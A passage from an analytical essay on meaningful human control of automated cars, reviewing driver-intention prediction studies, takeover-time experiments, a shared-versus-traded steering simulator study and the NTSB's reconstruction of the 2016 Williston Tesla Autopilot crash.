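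The balance factor was supposed to prevent extreme weights. It is the product of two terms. To get the first, the root-mean-square deviation of the weights from their ideal values is divided by the length of the vector of ideal weights, and the result is subtracted from 1. The second is the smallest ratio of any weight to its ideal value. Suppose the driver has a weight of 0.6 and the two others have 0.2 each, while the ideal is one third for everybody. The deviation is 0.189 and the length is 0.577, so the first term is 1 − 0.189/0.577, or 0.673. The second is 0.2 divided by one third, or 0.6, which gives a product of 0.404. The published value is 0.487, which matches the result without the division by 0.577.

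The error hardly matters, because the balance factor does not affect which path the car chooses unless the factor is zero. It depends only on the weights, so for any given set of weights it multiplies the totals of all four paths by the same number. If one path has 0.60 and another 0.50, they have about 0.24 and 0.20 after multiplication by 0.404, and the first still wins. If a designer gave the cyclist a weight of 0.001, the car would still choose a path, with almost no regard for her. If the weight were exactly zero, every path would have a total of zero and the calculation could not rank them. Suryana and colleagues write that designers may sometimes need to adjust the balance factor as well as the weights to get a different decision, but for a given set of weights, adjusting the factor cannot change the decision as long as it stays above zero. A designer can still use the factor as a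 sign that the weights are lopsided.

### Whose patience the car responds to

Both of Suryana's calculations are open to inspection, as he wanted. Anyone can look up the ten seconds and object to them, which they could not do with a large neural network trained on recorded driving. He and his co-authors also suggest working backwards, from the path a car took to the weights that would have produced it. A regulator could then check a manufacturer's claims about its priorities without seeing the source code. Since many sets of weights lead to the same path, a single manoeuvre would only narrow them down, and the regulator would need to watch the car in many different scenes.

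So far, the evidence comes from one simulated scene with one car and one cyclist, which cannot show whether real passengers or cyclists would prefer the car with the supervision layer. Suryana recommends asking people whether they feel a car tracks their reasons, and deriving the thresholds from human data.

Better thresholds would still not account for differences between drivers or trips. In the model, every driver loses patience after ten seconds, so the car would cross the line at the same moment whether the woman was late for a flight or was enjoying the evening and had no wish to pass anybody. Data from a thousand drivers might change the ten seconds to eight or to forty, but the car would then respond to the patience of an average driver. To respond to hers, it needs information about what she wants on this trip, and the model has no input for it.

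## Prediction studies: how far ahead a vehicle can infer what its driver intends

A driver can tell the car what they want on a trip, or the car can try to infer it from what they do. Engineers have worked on inference for about twenty years, partly because drivers often tell their cars very little. *Destination Prediction Based on Partial Trajectory Data* (Ebel, Göl and colleagues, 2020) reports that two-thirds of new-car buyers prefer a substitute to the built-in navigation system. If a driver enters an address into their phone instead, the car may not have the destination.

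### From measurements to probabilities

A program may infer an intended lane change or turn from the driver's gaze and head movements, the steering angle, the indicator, the car's position in its lane and the vehicles around it. It infers a destination from the route so far, a map, the time of day and past trips. Engineers fit a model to recordings of earlier drives, and the model uses these inputs to calculate a probability for each manoeuvre or destination.

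Some inputs take work to obtain. A camera facing the driver shows her eyes but not what she is looking at. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) describes a method that adds a camera facing the road and identifies, frame by frame, which object or part of the scene she is looking at.

Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, apply such a calculation to motorway driving. Their program observes a car from outside, as an automated vehicle would observe its neighbours. From each of 25 frames a second, it takes the car's speed and acceleration, along and across the lane, and the distance and relative speed of up to six nearby vehicles. It then revises the probabilities that the driver will stay in lane, move left or move right within a set time.

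As a simplified example, suppose the program gives a move to the left a probability of 10 percent and staying in lane 90 percent. It then detects a slight drift to the left, which is five times as common before such a move as in ordinary lane keeping. The odds of a move rise from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of 36 percent. A second, independent observation of the same strength would raise the probability to 74 percent.

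Such a probability is useful only if it is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 80 percent of the cases the program rates at 80 percent end in a lane change. In Kılınç and colleagues' more accurate model, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 5.6 percentage points, and a correction fitted to separate data reduced it to 2.2.

### Lane changes and turns, seconds ahead

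Much of the early work came from the Brain4Cars project. For *Car that Knows Before You Do* (2015), researchers filmed the driver and the road over 1,180 miles of ordinary driving by 10 people. Their model anticipated manoeuvres 3.5 seconds ahead with 80 percent precision and recall. Precision is the share of predictions that are right, and recall is the share of manoeuvres that the model predicts. *Brain4Cars* (2016) used a neural network and reached 84.5 percent precision and 77.1 percent recall at the same lead time. These models predict a manoeuvre only when its probability passes a threshold. Otherwise they predict by default that the driver will go straight on, as described in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Driver Activity Anticipation via Sensory-Fusion Architecture* (2015).

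Kılınç and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.5 percent for a horizon of one second, 95.2 percent for four seconds and 89.2 percent for six. But a six-second horizon includes any lane change within the next six seconds, so a prediction can count as correct when the car is already drifting towards the line. A drone made the recordings above motorways, by day and in sunny weather. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the model's observations end exactly three, two, one or zero seconds before the manoeuvre begins. Every method it compared did better as the manoeuvre came closer.

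Results also depend on the mix of cases in the test set. Kılınç and colleagues tested their models on equal numbers of lane changes and lane keeping, but real drivers keep their lane most of the time. At a horizon of four seconds, their best model recognised about 93 percent of the lane changes and wrongly predicted a lane change in 1.7 percent of the lane-keeping cases. If a driver changes lane once every 200 seconds, 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen moments fall in the four seconds before a lane change. The model would recognise about 19 of these and raise about 17 false alarms in the other 980, so almost half of its alarms would be false.

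People are not clearly better than automated systems at predicting lane changes. In *The PREVENTION Challenge* (2020), volunteers who watched recorded traffic recognised a lane change an average of 1.7 seconds before its midpoint, and those who answered earlier tended to make more mistakes.

Some drivers are also much harder to predict than others. *VISTA-DZ* (2026) deals with the dilemma zone, the stretch before a traffic light where a driver who sees it turn yellow might brake or carry on. The researchers tested the model on 20 drivers in a simulator, leaving each driver's data out of the training set when predicting that driver's choices. Its mean accuracy was 90 percent, but the mean can be a poor guide to how well the model predicts a particular driver, since it was right every time about one and only 66 percent of the time about another.

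### What an earlier warning costs

A designer can get earlier predictions by lowering the threshold to accept weaker signs, but ordinary driving also produces weak signs, which can then trigger false predictions. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) gives figures for this trade-off. The researchers tried to predict when drivers would switch off the automation and take back control, using 308 such events and 1,268 stretches of driving without one.

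With a strict threshold, the model raised a false alarm in 29 of the 1,268 uneventful stretches, or 2.3 percent. It detected 102 of the 308 takeovers, or 33.1 percent, with a median lead of one second. If the car needs at least a second's notice, only 61 takeovers, or 19.8 percent, were detected early enough. A looser threshold detected 176 takeovers, or 57.1 percent, but raised false alarms in 10 percent of the uneventful stretches.

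We can turn these percentages, which are not hourly rates, into a rough count of false alarms for the woman's forty-minute drive. Suppose the car made one such judgement every five seconds, 480 in all, and she never took over. The strict setting would produce about 11 false alarms and the loose one 48. Whether that is tolerable depends on how the car responds. She may never notice if it only gets ready to hand back the steering smoothly, but if it slows down or sounds a chime each time, she will probably turn the feature off during the drive.

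### When the automation does the steering

Brain4Cars could anticipate a turn because the driver was about to make it herself, and she looked and moved accordingly. Once the automation steers, her hands may rest on the wheel and she may look anywhere. The car's movements no longer reveal her intentions either, because an observer who sees the car drift left can predict what its software is about to do but learns nothing about whether she wants to overtake.

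Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BATON*, measured how much a model can still infer about a driver's intentions during everyday driving with Level 2 systems. They collected 162 hours of recordings from 150 drivers, including 1,793 takeovers. From five seconds of data, a model had to predict whether the driver would take back control within the next three seconds.

Wang and colleagues scored the models by the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over different thresholds. Random guessing scores about the share of cases in which a takeover follows, here 0.120. A standard model given data on the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel scored 0.478. The researchers then removed these inputs and ended each observation at least one second before the driver intervened. The score fell to 0.056, compared with 0.035 for guessing, so most of the model's apparent ability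 to predict takeovers had come from detecting ones already under way.

At one false alarm per hour of driving, the best model detected 28 percent of takeovers with data on the driver's inputs and at most 2 percent without it. Longer observations of 30 to 60 seconds did not help, and cabin video gave no useful improvement. Wang and colleagues suggest that gaze or physiological measurements might help. Their stricter test set contained only 92 takeovers. The recordings also lacked a full view of the surrounding traffic, so a better-equipped car may do somewhat better.

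There may also have been no intention to detect. Two seconds before braking for a van that cuts in, a driver has only a general readiness to intervene and a wish to arrive unharmed. No sensor can detect a proximal intention before the driver has formed it. If many takeovers are like this, monitoring the surrounding traffic would predict them better than monitoring the driver.

### Destinations, minutes ahead

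A driver going home intends to do so for the whole trip, so the vehicle has more time to infer that intention. In *Predestination*, Krumm and Horvitz (2006) used GPS positions from 169 drivers, mostly around Seattle, who made 7,335 trips lasting 14.4 minutes on average. They divided the area into 1,600 squares, each a kilometre wide, and calculated the probability that a trip would end in each square.

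They started from the places where the driver had stopped before, and allowed for new destinations by giving some probability to nearby squares and to the kinds of land where people usually stop. Few trips end in the middle of a lake. They then updated these probabilities with the typical length of car trips and with a measure of how directly the driver was heading for each square:

efficiency = (driving time from start to destination − driving time from here to destination) / time already spent driving

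Suppose the woman has been driving for 10 minutes. Her home is 40 minutes from the office and 30 minutes from where she is now, so its efficiency is (40 − 30)/10 = 1. Her gym is 20 minutes from the office and 18 minutes from where she is now, so its efficiency is (20 − 18)/10 = 0.2. People rarely take such a roundabout route, so the gym becomes a much less likely destination.

With nearly complete knowledge of a driver's usual destinations, the median error in the predicted destination was 2 kilometres halfway through a trip. With only the data from earlier days of the study, which lasted about two weeks per driver, it was 3 kilometres. Knowing a driver's habits makes a large difference. In *Real Time Destination Prediction Based On Efficient Routes* (2006), Krumm had used driving efficiency without personal history and could predict the destination only to within about 10 kilometres at the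 halfway point.

Recent studies also rely on personal history. In *Individual mobility prediction by considering current traveling features and historical activity chain*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025) combined the current trip with earlier ones for 20 private-car drivers in Shenzhen and improved accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 percent over four other methods. In *IoT-Driven Destination Prediction in Smart Urban Mobility*, Firmino Junior, Nobre Neto and colleagues (2025) used data from 23 vehicles and reached a precision of 61 percent with one model and 59 percent with a simpler one. Adding the day of the week improved precision in most cases.

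Not all such results are clearly early predictions. *TraveL* (2026) tests destination prediction only after the model has received 50 to 87.5 percent of the path, and *TrajMamba* (2025) hides only the last five recorded points of a trip. On the woman's drive home, the *TraveL* test would begin about twenty minutes after she set off. That may be early enough to suggest a parking space, but too late to choose between the motorway and the road along the river.

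### What a correct prediction leaves out

Kılınç and colleagues define the intention to change lane as a lane change that occurs within the prediction horizon. This definition is convenient for training a model, but it implies that a driver who means to move left, notices a motorcycle and stays in her lane never intended to move. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) describes signs of such hesitation, such as drifting towards the next lane and then returning to the centre. These signs help a model predict that no lane change will follow, but they don't show whether the driver still wants to make one.

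The same behaviour can also serve different aims. A model may correctly predict that the woman will take the next exit, but she could be going home, fetching a prescription or collecting her son. The car needs to know her reason only if the exit is closed. Another pharmacy may then do as well as the first, but another school will not. Tracking depends on hypothetical cases like this one, so a record of past trips helps only if it contains similar cases.

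Sometimes a driver's behaviour does not reflect their preference. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) notes that it is difficult to tell how much a navigation service guided an observed route. A car that learned from such routes might infer that its driver likes the motorway when she was only following her phone's directions.

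Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*, tried to add reasons for manoeuvres to the data. Annotators watched 1,568 short driving videos and chose explanations for each manoeuvre from fixed lists, with help from recordings of the driver's gaze. Ambiguous cases were settled by the votes and comments of ten annotators. The explanations did not come from the drivers, who might have known their own reasons. One explanation on the list, that the road is clear ahead in the left lane, may explain why the driver could move left at that moment, but not why she wanted to.

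Even an accurate model of a driver's motives would not show what the car should do. A good model of a driver who habitually follows lorries too closely will predict that she will do so again. In Veluwenkamp's terms, the model may have identified her motivating reason, but the short gap is still a normative reason to drop back.

### Asking the driver or watching her

Asking for the destination is usually better than inferring it. One answer at the start tells the car where to go, and that information remains useful for the next forty minutes. *Predestination* could only estimate the destination to within a couple of kilometres after half the trip. A driverless taxi needs a destination before it can set off. A private car with a record of its owner's habits could combine the two methods by suggesting "Home?" and letting her confirm or correct it.

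Nobody can answer a question about every lane change, but the woman could say at the start that she prefers a calm drive to a fast one. The car could then apply that preference whenever it met a lorry, without trying to infer it from her face each time. She would need an easy way to change it, because people forget to mention things and change their minds on the way.

Asking the driver also requires less surveillance. A system that infers intentions from gaze has to film her continuously, and one that learns her destinations has to store where she goes. Even speed data can reveal a driver's destinations. *Elastic Pathing* (2014) describes how to estimate a driver's path from a known starting point and a record of speed. Single estimates were often wrong, but estimates from repeated trips to the same place reinforced one another, and the researchers expected to identify every commonly visited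 location over time.

Wang and colleagues obtained explicit permission from the drivers who contributed to *BATON*, removed the raw coordinates from the benchmark and blurred the faces of other people in the car. They release raw video of drivers only under strict screening, and contributors can withdraw their recordings. A manufacturer can also keep the data in the vehicle. Data Center Knowledge, a trade publication, reports that Mercedes-Benz trained its destination model inside the car and, because of privacy concerns, did not send data from the first generation of these systems to the cloud. Keeping the data in the car protects the woman from some outsiders, but anyone who borrows it may still see the car's prediction of where she will go on a Thursday evening.

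## Experiments: the seconds a driver needs, and whether control can be measured

When a car's automation reaches a limit, the person at the wheel must take over the driving, which is harder than choosing a destination. Psychologists and engineers have timed this handover in well over a hundred experiments, most of them since 2015. More recently, Suryana and his co-authors used a driving simulator to test whether a car's steering data can show that its driver has meaningful control over it.

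### The standard experiment

A participant sits in a driving simulator with the automation on, her hands off the wheel and her feet off the pedals. She may watch the road, or the researchers may have her read a text, watch a film or do a memory task. Then a sound, light or vibration signals her to take over, for example because two crashed vehicles are blocking the lane ahead. The simulator records the takeover time, which runs from this request until she first brakes, steers or presses a button. In experiments without a request, it runs from the event that requires her to take over.

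Researchers also set a time budget, which is how long the participant has before the car hits the obstacle or the automation stops working. Some also measure the quality of the takeover, including how hard she brakes, how sharply she steers and how close she comes to a collision.

Researchers define taking over differently. Many say a driver has taken over once she has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. Others use a threshold for how abruptly the wheel moves, and some only say that the driver gave "an input". We therefore shouldn't read much into a difference of a few tenths of a second between two laboratories' results.

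### Twenty-six drivers in no hurry

Most early experiments put drivers in urgent situations. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied more ordinary, planned handovers, such as the one before a motorway exit. In a simulator, 26 participants gave up or resumed control when the car prompted them. While the automation was on, they either monitored it or read a newspaper. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017), the drivers were 20 to 52 years old, the car travelled at 70 miles per hour (113 km/h), and prompts came every 30 to 45 seconds.

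The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Those with a newspaper responded more slowly, and their times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed 25 earlier studies, in which mean takeover times ranged from 1.14 to 15 seconds and averaged 2.96 seconds. Drivers in those studies got between zero and 30 seconds' notice, with an average of 6.4 seconds.

The longest times therefore reflect how long a person may take when nothing is pressing, which can be much longer than she needs. They still matter for planned handovers. *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) urges designers to consider the whole range of times, not just the average. A car that allowed every driver only the average time would give slower drivers too little.

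Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, use the range of takeover times, 2 to 26 seconds, to argue that the manufacturer and the law may hold a driver responsible for taking over when she is psychologically or physically unable to do it in time. This seems right, but the figure of 26 seconds is weak evidence for it, because the driver who took that long was in no danger. A better argument would start from how drivers respond when they have to hurry.

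### What makes drivers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the broadest evidence on how long drivers take to resume control. It combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Mean takeover times across 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

The average combines results from very different tasks. In one study, participants had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds. Drivers in another had a 60-second countdown to take over, and took 19.8 seconds. Zhang and colleagues explain such differences by distinguishing a driver's ability to respond quickly from her motivation to do so, a distinction taken from research on ordinary braking. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats before they take the wheel.

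Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions within the same study to separate what affects take-over time. Drivers with a large time budget took 1.35 seconds longer than those with a small one. Holding a device such as a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds, but a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment than the first. In a few studies, drivers who had their eyes closed beforehand needed 1.19 seconds more than alert drivers with nothing else to do.

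They then fitted a statistical model to all 520 means. Each influence adds to or subtracts from the natural logarithm of the takeover time, so in seconds it multiplies the result. For a car at Level 3 or above, an audible request, a visual task without a handheld device, high urgency and no other traffic to consider, the model gives

exp(1.062 + 0.285 − 0.213 + 0.098 − 0.466) ≈ 2.15 seconds.

The table shows what happens to this baseline when one thing changes.

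| Change from the baseline | Estimated mean takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 |
| The driver holds a device | 2.71 |
| She has to take other road users into account | 2.58 |
| The request has no sound | 2.66 |
| The request also vibrates | 1.80 |
| She has no visual task | 1.95 |
| The car is at Level 2 | 1.62 |
| Urgency is medium | 2.75 |
| Urgency is low | 3.43 |

Because the influences multiply, together they can cause a long delay. Even in an urgent situation, a driver with a phone in her hand and other traffic around her needs an estimated 3.25 seconds (2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20).

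Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, although older people generally react more slowly. They suggest that older drivers may compensate by driving more cautiously or by becoming less absorbed in other tasks.

These averages make drivers look somewhat faster than they are. Participants who never took over usually had no takeover time to include, so the worst responses are missing from the means. A crash is also more likely to involve an exceptionally slow driver than an average one. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a higher mean takeover time had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), but they warn that their analysis can't determine how much time would be safe.

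### Taking the wheel and regaining control

A driver who responds to a request notices the signal, works out what it means, decides what to do, moves her hands and feet to the controls and then acts. Researchers can measure when she looks up, when her eyes reach the road, when her hands reach the wheel and when she first steers or brakes, but none of these moments marks when she understands the traffic around her.

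In many experiments, turning the steering wheel two degrees is enough to count as a takeover. A driver who grabs the wheel and jerks it slightly may pass that threshold without knowing whether there is a motorcycle in the next lane. The simulator would still record that she took control, and her recorded time may be shorter than that of a driver who checked her mirror first.

A fast takeover can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A short takeover time often means that the situation was desperate. Requests that indicate where the hazard is did not shorten the mean takeover time, but they may still improve the takeover by helping the driver choose the right response.

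In Michon's terms, drivers recover the operational layer first. In simple traffic, a driver can steady the car within a few seconds, but tactical decisions, such as whether to brake behind an obstacle or go round it, benefit from a longer handover. The strategic plan needs no recovery, since the woman who was reading on her way home has intended to go home the whole time. But when the request to take over sounds, she has no proximal intention that fits the road ahead and has to form one.

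One review of eleven studies, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds to take over successfully. Another, of 17 studies, considered 10 seconds adequate but added that this depends on the driver's state and the circumstances. Both figures are several times the average takeover time, as we would expect if drivers first touch the wheel well before they can respond competently.

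The difference also affects responsibility. Calvert and colleagues define operational control as the ability to interact with the vehicle's actuators, the parts that steer and brake it. A driver has this ability whenever the wheel and pedals are connected and within reach. Calvert and colleagues argue that accident analyses show that some drivers had operational control but could not exercise meaningful control in the emergency.

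### From seconds to metres

At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres every second. It covers 72 metres in 2 seconds, 98 metres in the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, 361 metres in 10 seconds and 939 metres in 26 seconds.

Suppose the woman is reading a message on her phone while a Level 3 system drives at this speed, and its sensors detect a pallet on the road 200 metres ahead. She has 5.5 seconds. With a phone in her hand and other cars around her, her estimated takeover time is 3.25 seconds, in which the car covers 117 metres. If she then brakes as hard as a good car can on a dry road, at about 8 metres per second squared, she needs another

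36.1² / (2 × 8) ≈ 82 metres,

and stops about a metre short of the pallet. If she is one second slower, she hits it at roughly 85 km/h. If the car brakes by itself as soon as it detects the pallet, it stops with 118 metres to spare.

This case favours the driver, because it assumes that she brakes fully at once without first considering whether to swerve. Even so, asking her to take over is a bad plan, because she cannot reliably form the intention to brake and carry it out before the car reaches the pallet. But she set out to get home unharmed, and the car has had this information, or should have had it, since the start of the trip. When an event leaves less time than the person needs, the vehicle has to serve that aim by itself.

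Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reached a similar conclusion through philosophy, arguing that more automation can bring more human control. The experiments make their argument hard to reject when a driver has less than a certain number of seconds to respond. That number varies between drivers, and a car can't predict whether its driver will take two seconds or five. It would therefore be sensible for the car to start braking while it alerts her, so that if she responds slowly, she loses only the chance to influence the manoeuvre.

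The argument does not apply to handovers that the car can predict. If its operational design domain ends at a known exit, it can prompt the driver to take over two kilometres earlier. At 130 km/h that gives her 55 seconds, more than twice the longest time in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment. She has time to put down her phone, look around and decide whether she would rather stop for a break. There is then no justification for the vehicle to decide on her behalf, and the law may in any case prescribe how much notice she must get.

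Some hazards are more predictable than a pallet in the road but less predictable than an exit, and a car with better information might foresee them. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza studied how drivers respond when the vehicle in front suddenly leaves the lane, and one of their conditions included a takeover request 18 seconds before a collision. At 130 km/h, a car would have to issue that request 650 metres before a stationary obstacle, while another vehicle blocked its view. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles because they think engineers should give drivers more time rather than try to make them react faster.

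### When the car gives no warning

Of the 520 mean times in the meta-analysis, 486 come from conditions where the driver received a takeover request. That matches the situation of a driver on standby at Level 3, but a supervising driver at Level 2 may have to notice and correct a mistake without any alert.

Suryana and his co-authors studied this situation with 24 people aged 23 to 36, most of them students or researchers. The participants wore virtual-reality headsets and held a steering wheel that could push back. They drove along a two-way rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, without control of the accelerator or brakes. They had to overtake slower vehicles while avoiding oncoming traffic. In every automated drive, the automation failed once without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist beside the car.

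The researchers compared two ways of sharing the steering:

- Under **haptic shared control**, the driver and the automation can both apply force to the wheel at the same time. The driver feels where the automation wants to go and can give way or push against it.
- Under **traded control**, only one of them steers. If the driver pushes hard enough, the automation switches off for a second. When she stops pushing, it gradually takes over again.

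After practising, each participant drove once manually and then four times in each mode, in random order. After each automated drive, they rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five came from three of the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed for systems under meaningful human control. The researchers left out the remaining property, the moral operational design domain, because it was the same in both modes. The other two statements were about safety and trust.

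The table shows how much lower the ratings were under traded control, according to a model that also took the participants' steering into account.

| What participants rated | Traded control compared with shared control | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| They had sufficient control | −1.03 | Yes |
| The car understood their intentions | −0.38 | No |
| They understood the car's behaviour | −0.85 | Yes |
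| They and the car worked towards the same goal | −0.79 | Yes |
| They felt responsible for the driving | −0.28 | No |
| They felt safe | −1.17 | Yes |
| They trusted the car | −0.68 | Yes |

The participants' comments help explain the preference for shared control. Several said that they had to readapt after abrupt changes under traded control, while the shared wheel gave them continuous access to the steering. But people disliked force against their intention in either mode. One participant felt less responsible under shared control because the car seemed to force certain movements, and one felt less responsible under traded control because the wheel could be left to turn by itself.

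### What the steering data predicted

Suryana and his co-authors also calculated eight measures from the recorded driving, and had made predictions for each. These included the driver's reaction time after the failure, the greatest force on the wheel, the conflict between the driver's steering force and the automation's, and the shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist.

They predicted that the two modes would differ on all eight measures, and found clear differences on three. Under traded control, drivers took longer to react (by 1.33 standard deviations), applied more peak force (by 0.57) and took over less often (by 1.37). Differences on the other five measures, including the time to collision, did not meet their criterion.

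Suryana interprets the faster reactions and more frequent takeovers as a sign that shared control keeps drivers engaged. That may be true, but his way of counting takeovers favours this result. He records one whenever the driver's force on the wheel exceeds the level that would switch off the automation under traded control. Under traded control, one firm push switches off the automation for a second, so the driver doesn't need to push again immediately. Under shared control, the automation keeps pushing back, and the driver may cross the threshold several times while correcting a single mistake. The higher count could therefore mean that drivers spent longer pushing against the automation.

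The researchers had also predicted 15 links between the measures and the ratings, but confirmed only one: the more the driver's and the automation's steering forces conflicted, the less the driver felt that the car had understood her intentions. The dissertation gives different thresholds for statistical significance in different places, but the count is the same under each.

Contrary to the prediction, participants who reacted later to the failure tended to feel more in control. Suryana considers whether feeling in control had made them complacent, but this doesn't fit the finding that shared control had both higher ratings and shorter reaction times. He also suggests that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which people may experience more strongly as their own action. Whatever the explanation, it is unwise to infer from a driver's sense of control that she would act in time.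 The Tesla drivers who felt safe because they thought they could always step in may have been right, but their feeling isn't evidence that they could.

### Tracking in the data, and tracing outside it

Suryana concludes that vehicle data can reveal tracking in particular events, but cannot by itself reveal tracing. The two claims have rather different support.

The case for tracking rests largely on the conflict in steering force. If the driver pulls left to avoid the motorcyclist while the automation pulls right, the car is not following her intention at that moment, and the recording shows this. The participants' ratings agreed. However, Suryana's final chapter overstates the test results when it describes reaction times, steering forces and interventions as closely linked to drivers' perceived control and trust. Twenty-four participants may have been too few to confirm the 14 unconfirmed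 predictions, but those predictions can't count as evidence for the measures.

He suspects that part of the problem is how he calculated the measures. Several averaged the driver's steering over the whole drive, which could hide a brief disagreement near the motorcyclist. He says people seem to judge the automation by individual events, so he recommends measuring the forces around each one. This proposal is reasonable but still needs to be tested in another experiment.

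Even a perfect record of steering conflict would show only whether the car followed a proximal intention. In this experiment the driver was always right and the automation always wrong. In Lucy's case the automation was right, because she wanted to keep straight on and her car swerved to avoid a wreck she hadn't seen. A sensor in her steering wheel would have recorded a sharp conflict even though the swerve served her plan to get home safely. An engineer who used conflict as a measure of poor tracking would count the swerve as a failure. Suryana acknowledges that future studies should include situations in which the car does better than the driver.

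The experiment could not reveal much about the participants' wider plans either. They had no destination of their own, could not slow down, and had to keep overtaking. A participant who would have preferred to stay behind the next vehicle and arrive later had no way to show it, so no measure of tracking could have detected that preference.

As for tracing, the ratings of responsibility did not differ between the modes, and none of the predicted links with the steering data were found. In their comments, participants said they felt more responsible when overtaking or when they distrusted the system, and less responsible on a straight, monotonous road or in light traffic.

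Suryana's exploratory estimates do not support his theory that too much steering conflict reduces responsibility under shared control and too little reduces it under traded control. The estimates point the other way. More conflict went with less felt responsibility under traded control (a slope of −0.27), while the slope under shared control was slightly positive (0.16) and not significant. He based the theory on what a few participants wrote.

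The steering data could not establish tracing for simpler reasons as well. The researchers told all participants that they were responsible and that the automation might fail, so their answers about feeling responsible may partly reflect this instruction. More importantly, tracing requires understanding, not just a feeling of responsibility, and the person who has that understanding may be an engineer who was not in the simulator. No measurement of the driver's hands could show what that engineer knew. Finding out would require reading design documents and interviewing people.

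### Danger, boredom and habit

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. A simulator lets researchers repeat the same near-collision without hurting anybody, but participants know they are in no danger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may respond less urgently when they perceive less risk. If so, drivers could respond faster on the road than in the experiments. The comparisons between conditions are probably more reliable than the times themselves. For example, we can be fairly confident that holding a phone slows a driver's response, but much less confident that the delay is 1.33 seconds.

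Other features of the experiments make participants take over faster than they would on the road. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, and drivers respond about a second faster after a single earlier takeover. Eriksson and Stanton's participants could expect a prompt within 45 seconds of the last one. In Suryana's experiment, the automation put the car on course to hit a motorcyclist in all eight automated drives, so most participants were probably watching for it by the third.

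Real automation is duller than an experiment. Calvert and colleagues report that operators of ships that automatically hold their position described their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic". A motorway driver may go for weeks without having to correct her car, which is longer than any participant spends in a simulator. Tiredness, alcohol and sleep would matter too, but few experiments include them.

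Habit could make a driver faster or slower to take over. After a year with the car, she may have learned which junctions it handles badly and have her hands on the wheel before anything goes wrong. Or she may have stopped expecting trouble and need several seconds to believe that she really has to drive. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show which is more common.

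## Crash investigations: when a driver's actions and wider aims came apart

Crashes on public roads involve the real danger and long habits that simulator studies lack. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, reconstructs selected crashes from vehicle data, phone records and interviews. It states a probable cause and makes recommendations but does not assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages over the accidents they describe. Two of the following crashes have an NTSB report, and the third went to a jury, which had to assign blame.

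### Williston: 37 minutes on Autopilot

On 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man was driving his Tesla Model S from a job in Cedar Key, Florida, to his next one in North Carolina. He was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that he was supposed to supervise. Near Williston, an oncoming lorry turned left across his side of the road. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off the car's roof and killed him.

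The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the trip, mostly from the car's own data:

- 3:55 p.m.: The trip begins. Autopilot is on for 37 of the next 41 minutes.
- 4:30: The car slows almost to a stop and the driver takes over. About twelve seconds later, he switches the automatic steering back on.
- 4:34:21: He raises the set speed to 74 mph (119 km/h), on a road with a limit of 65. This is his last recorded action.
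- 4:36:02: The car comes over a slight rise, 345 metres before the junction. The two drivers can now see each other.
- 4:36:13: The car hits the trailer at 74 mph. Neither the driver nor the automation has braked or steered.

The driver had up to 10.4 seconds to see the lorry. The car needed about 68 metres to stop under hard braking, so he could have waited eight seconds after the rise and still stopped in time. He had less time to recognise the danger because the lorry began turning only after the car came into view, but the NTSB concluded that either driver could have prevented the crash.

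The automation could not have done so, because it never identified the lorry. Tesla had designed its collision warning and emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for crossing traffic. The federal vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, asked a dozen manufacturers about their emergency braking, and none had designed it for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year. The regulator closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect.

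The NTSB gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It said Autopilot's design contributed to this overreliance by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against. Investigators could not establish why he was inattentive. They found no evidence that he was using his phone or laptops, though damage to the phone and one laptop made the examination inconclusive.

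### The control gap and the warnings

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio base their idea of a control gap on their reading of this crash. The driver had chosen to let the car control the steering and speed, and it did, but neither he nor the car was doing what his wish to arrive safely required.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give two explanations for this. Just before the crash, the car did not detect the lorry. Earlier, it had not detected that the driver was in no position to intervene, so it could not slow down and stop in the emergency lane when he did not respond to its repeated requests to stay alert. They add that he had not touched the controls for a long time.

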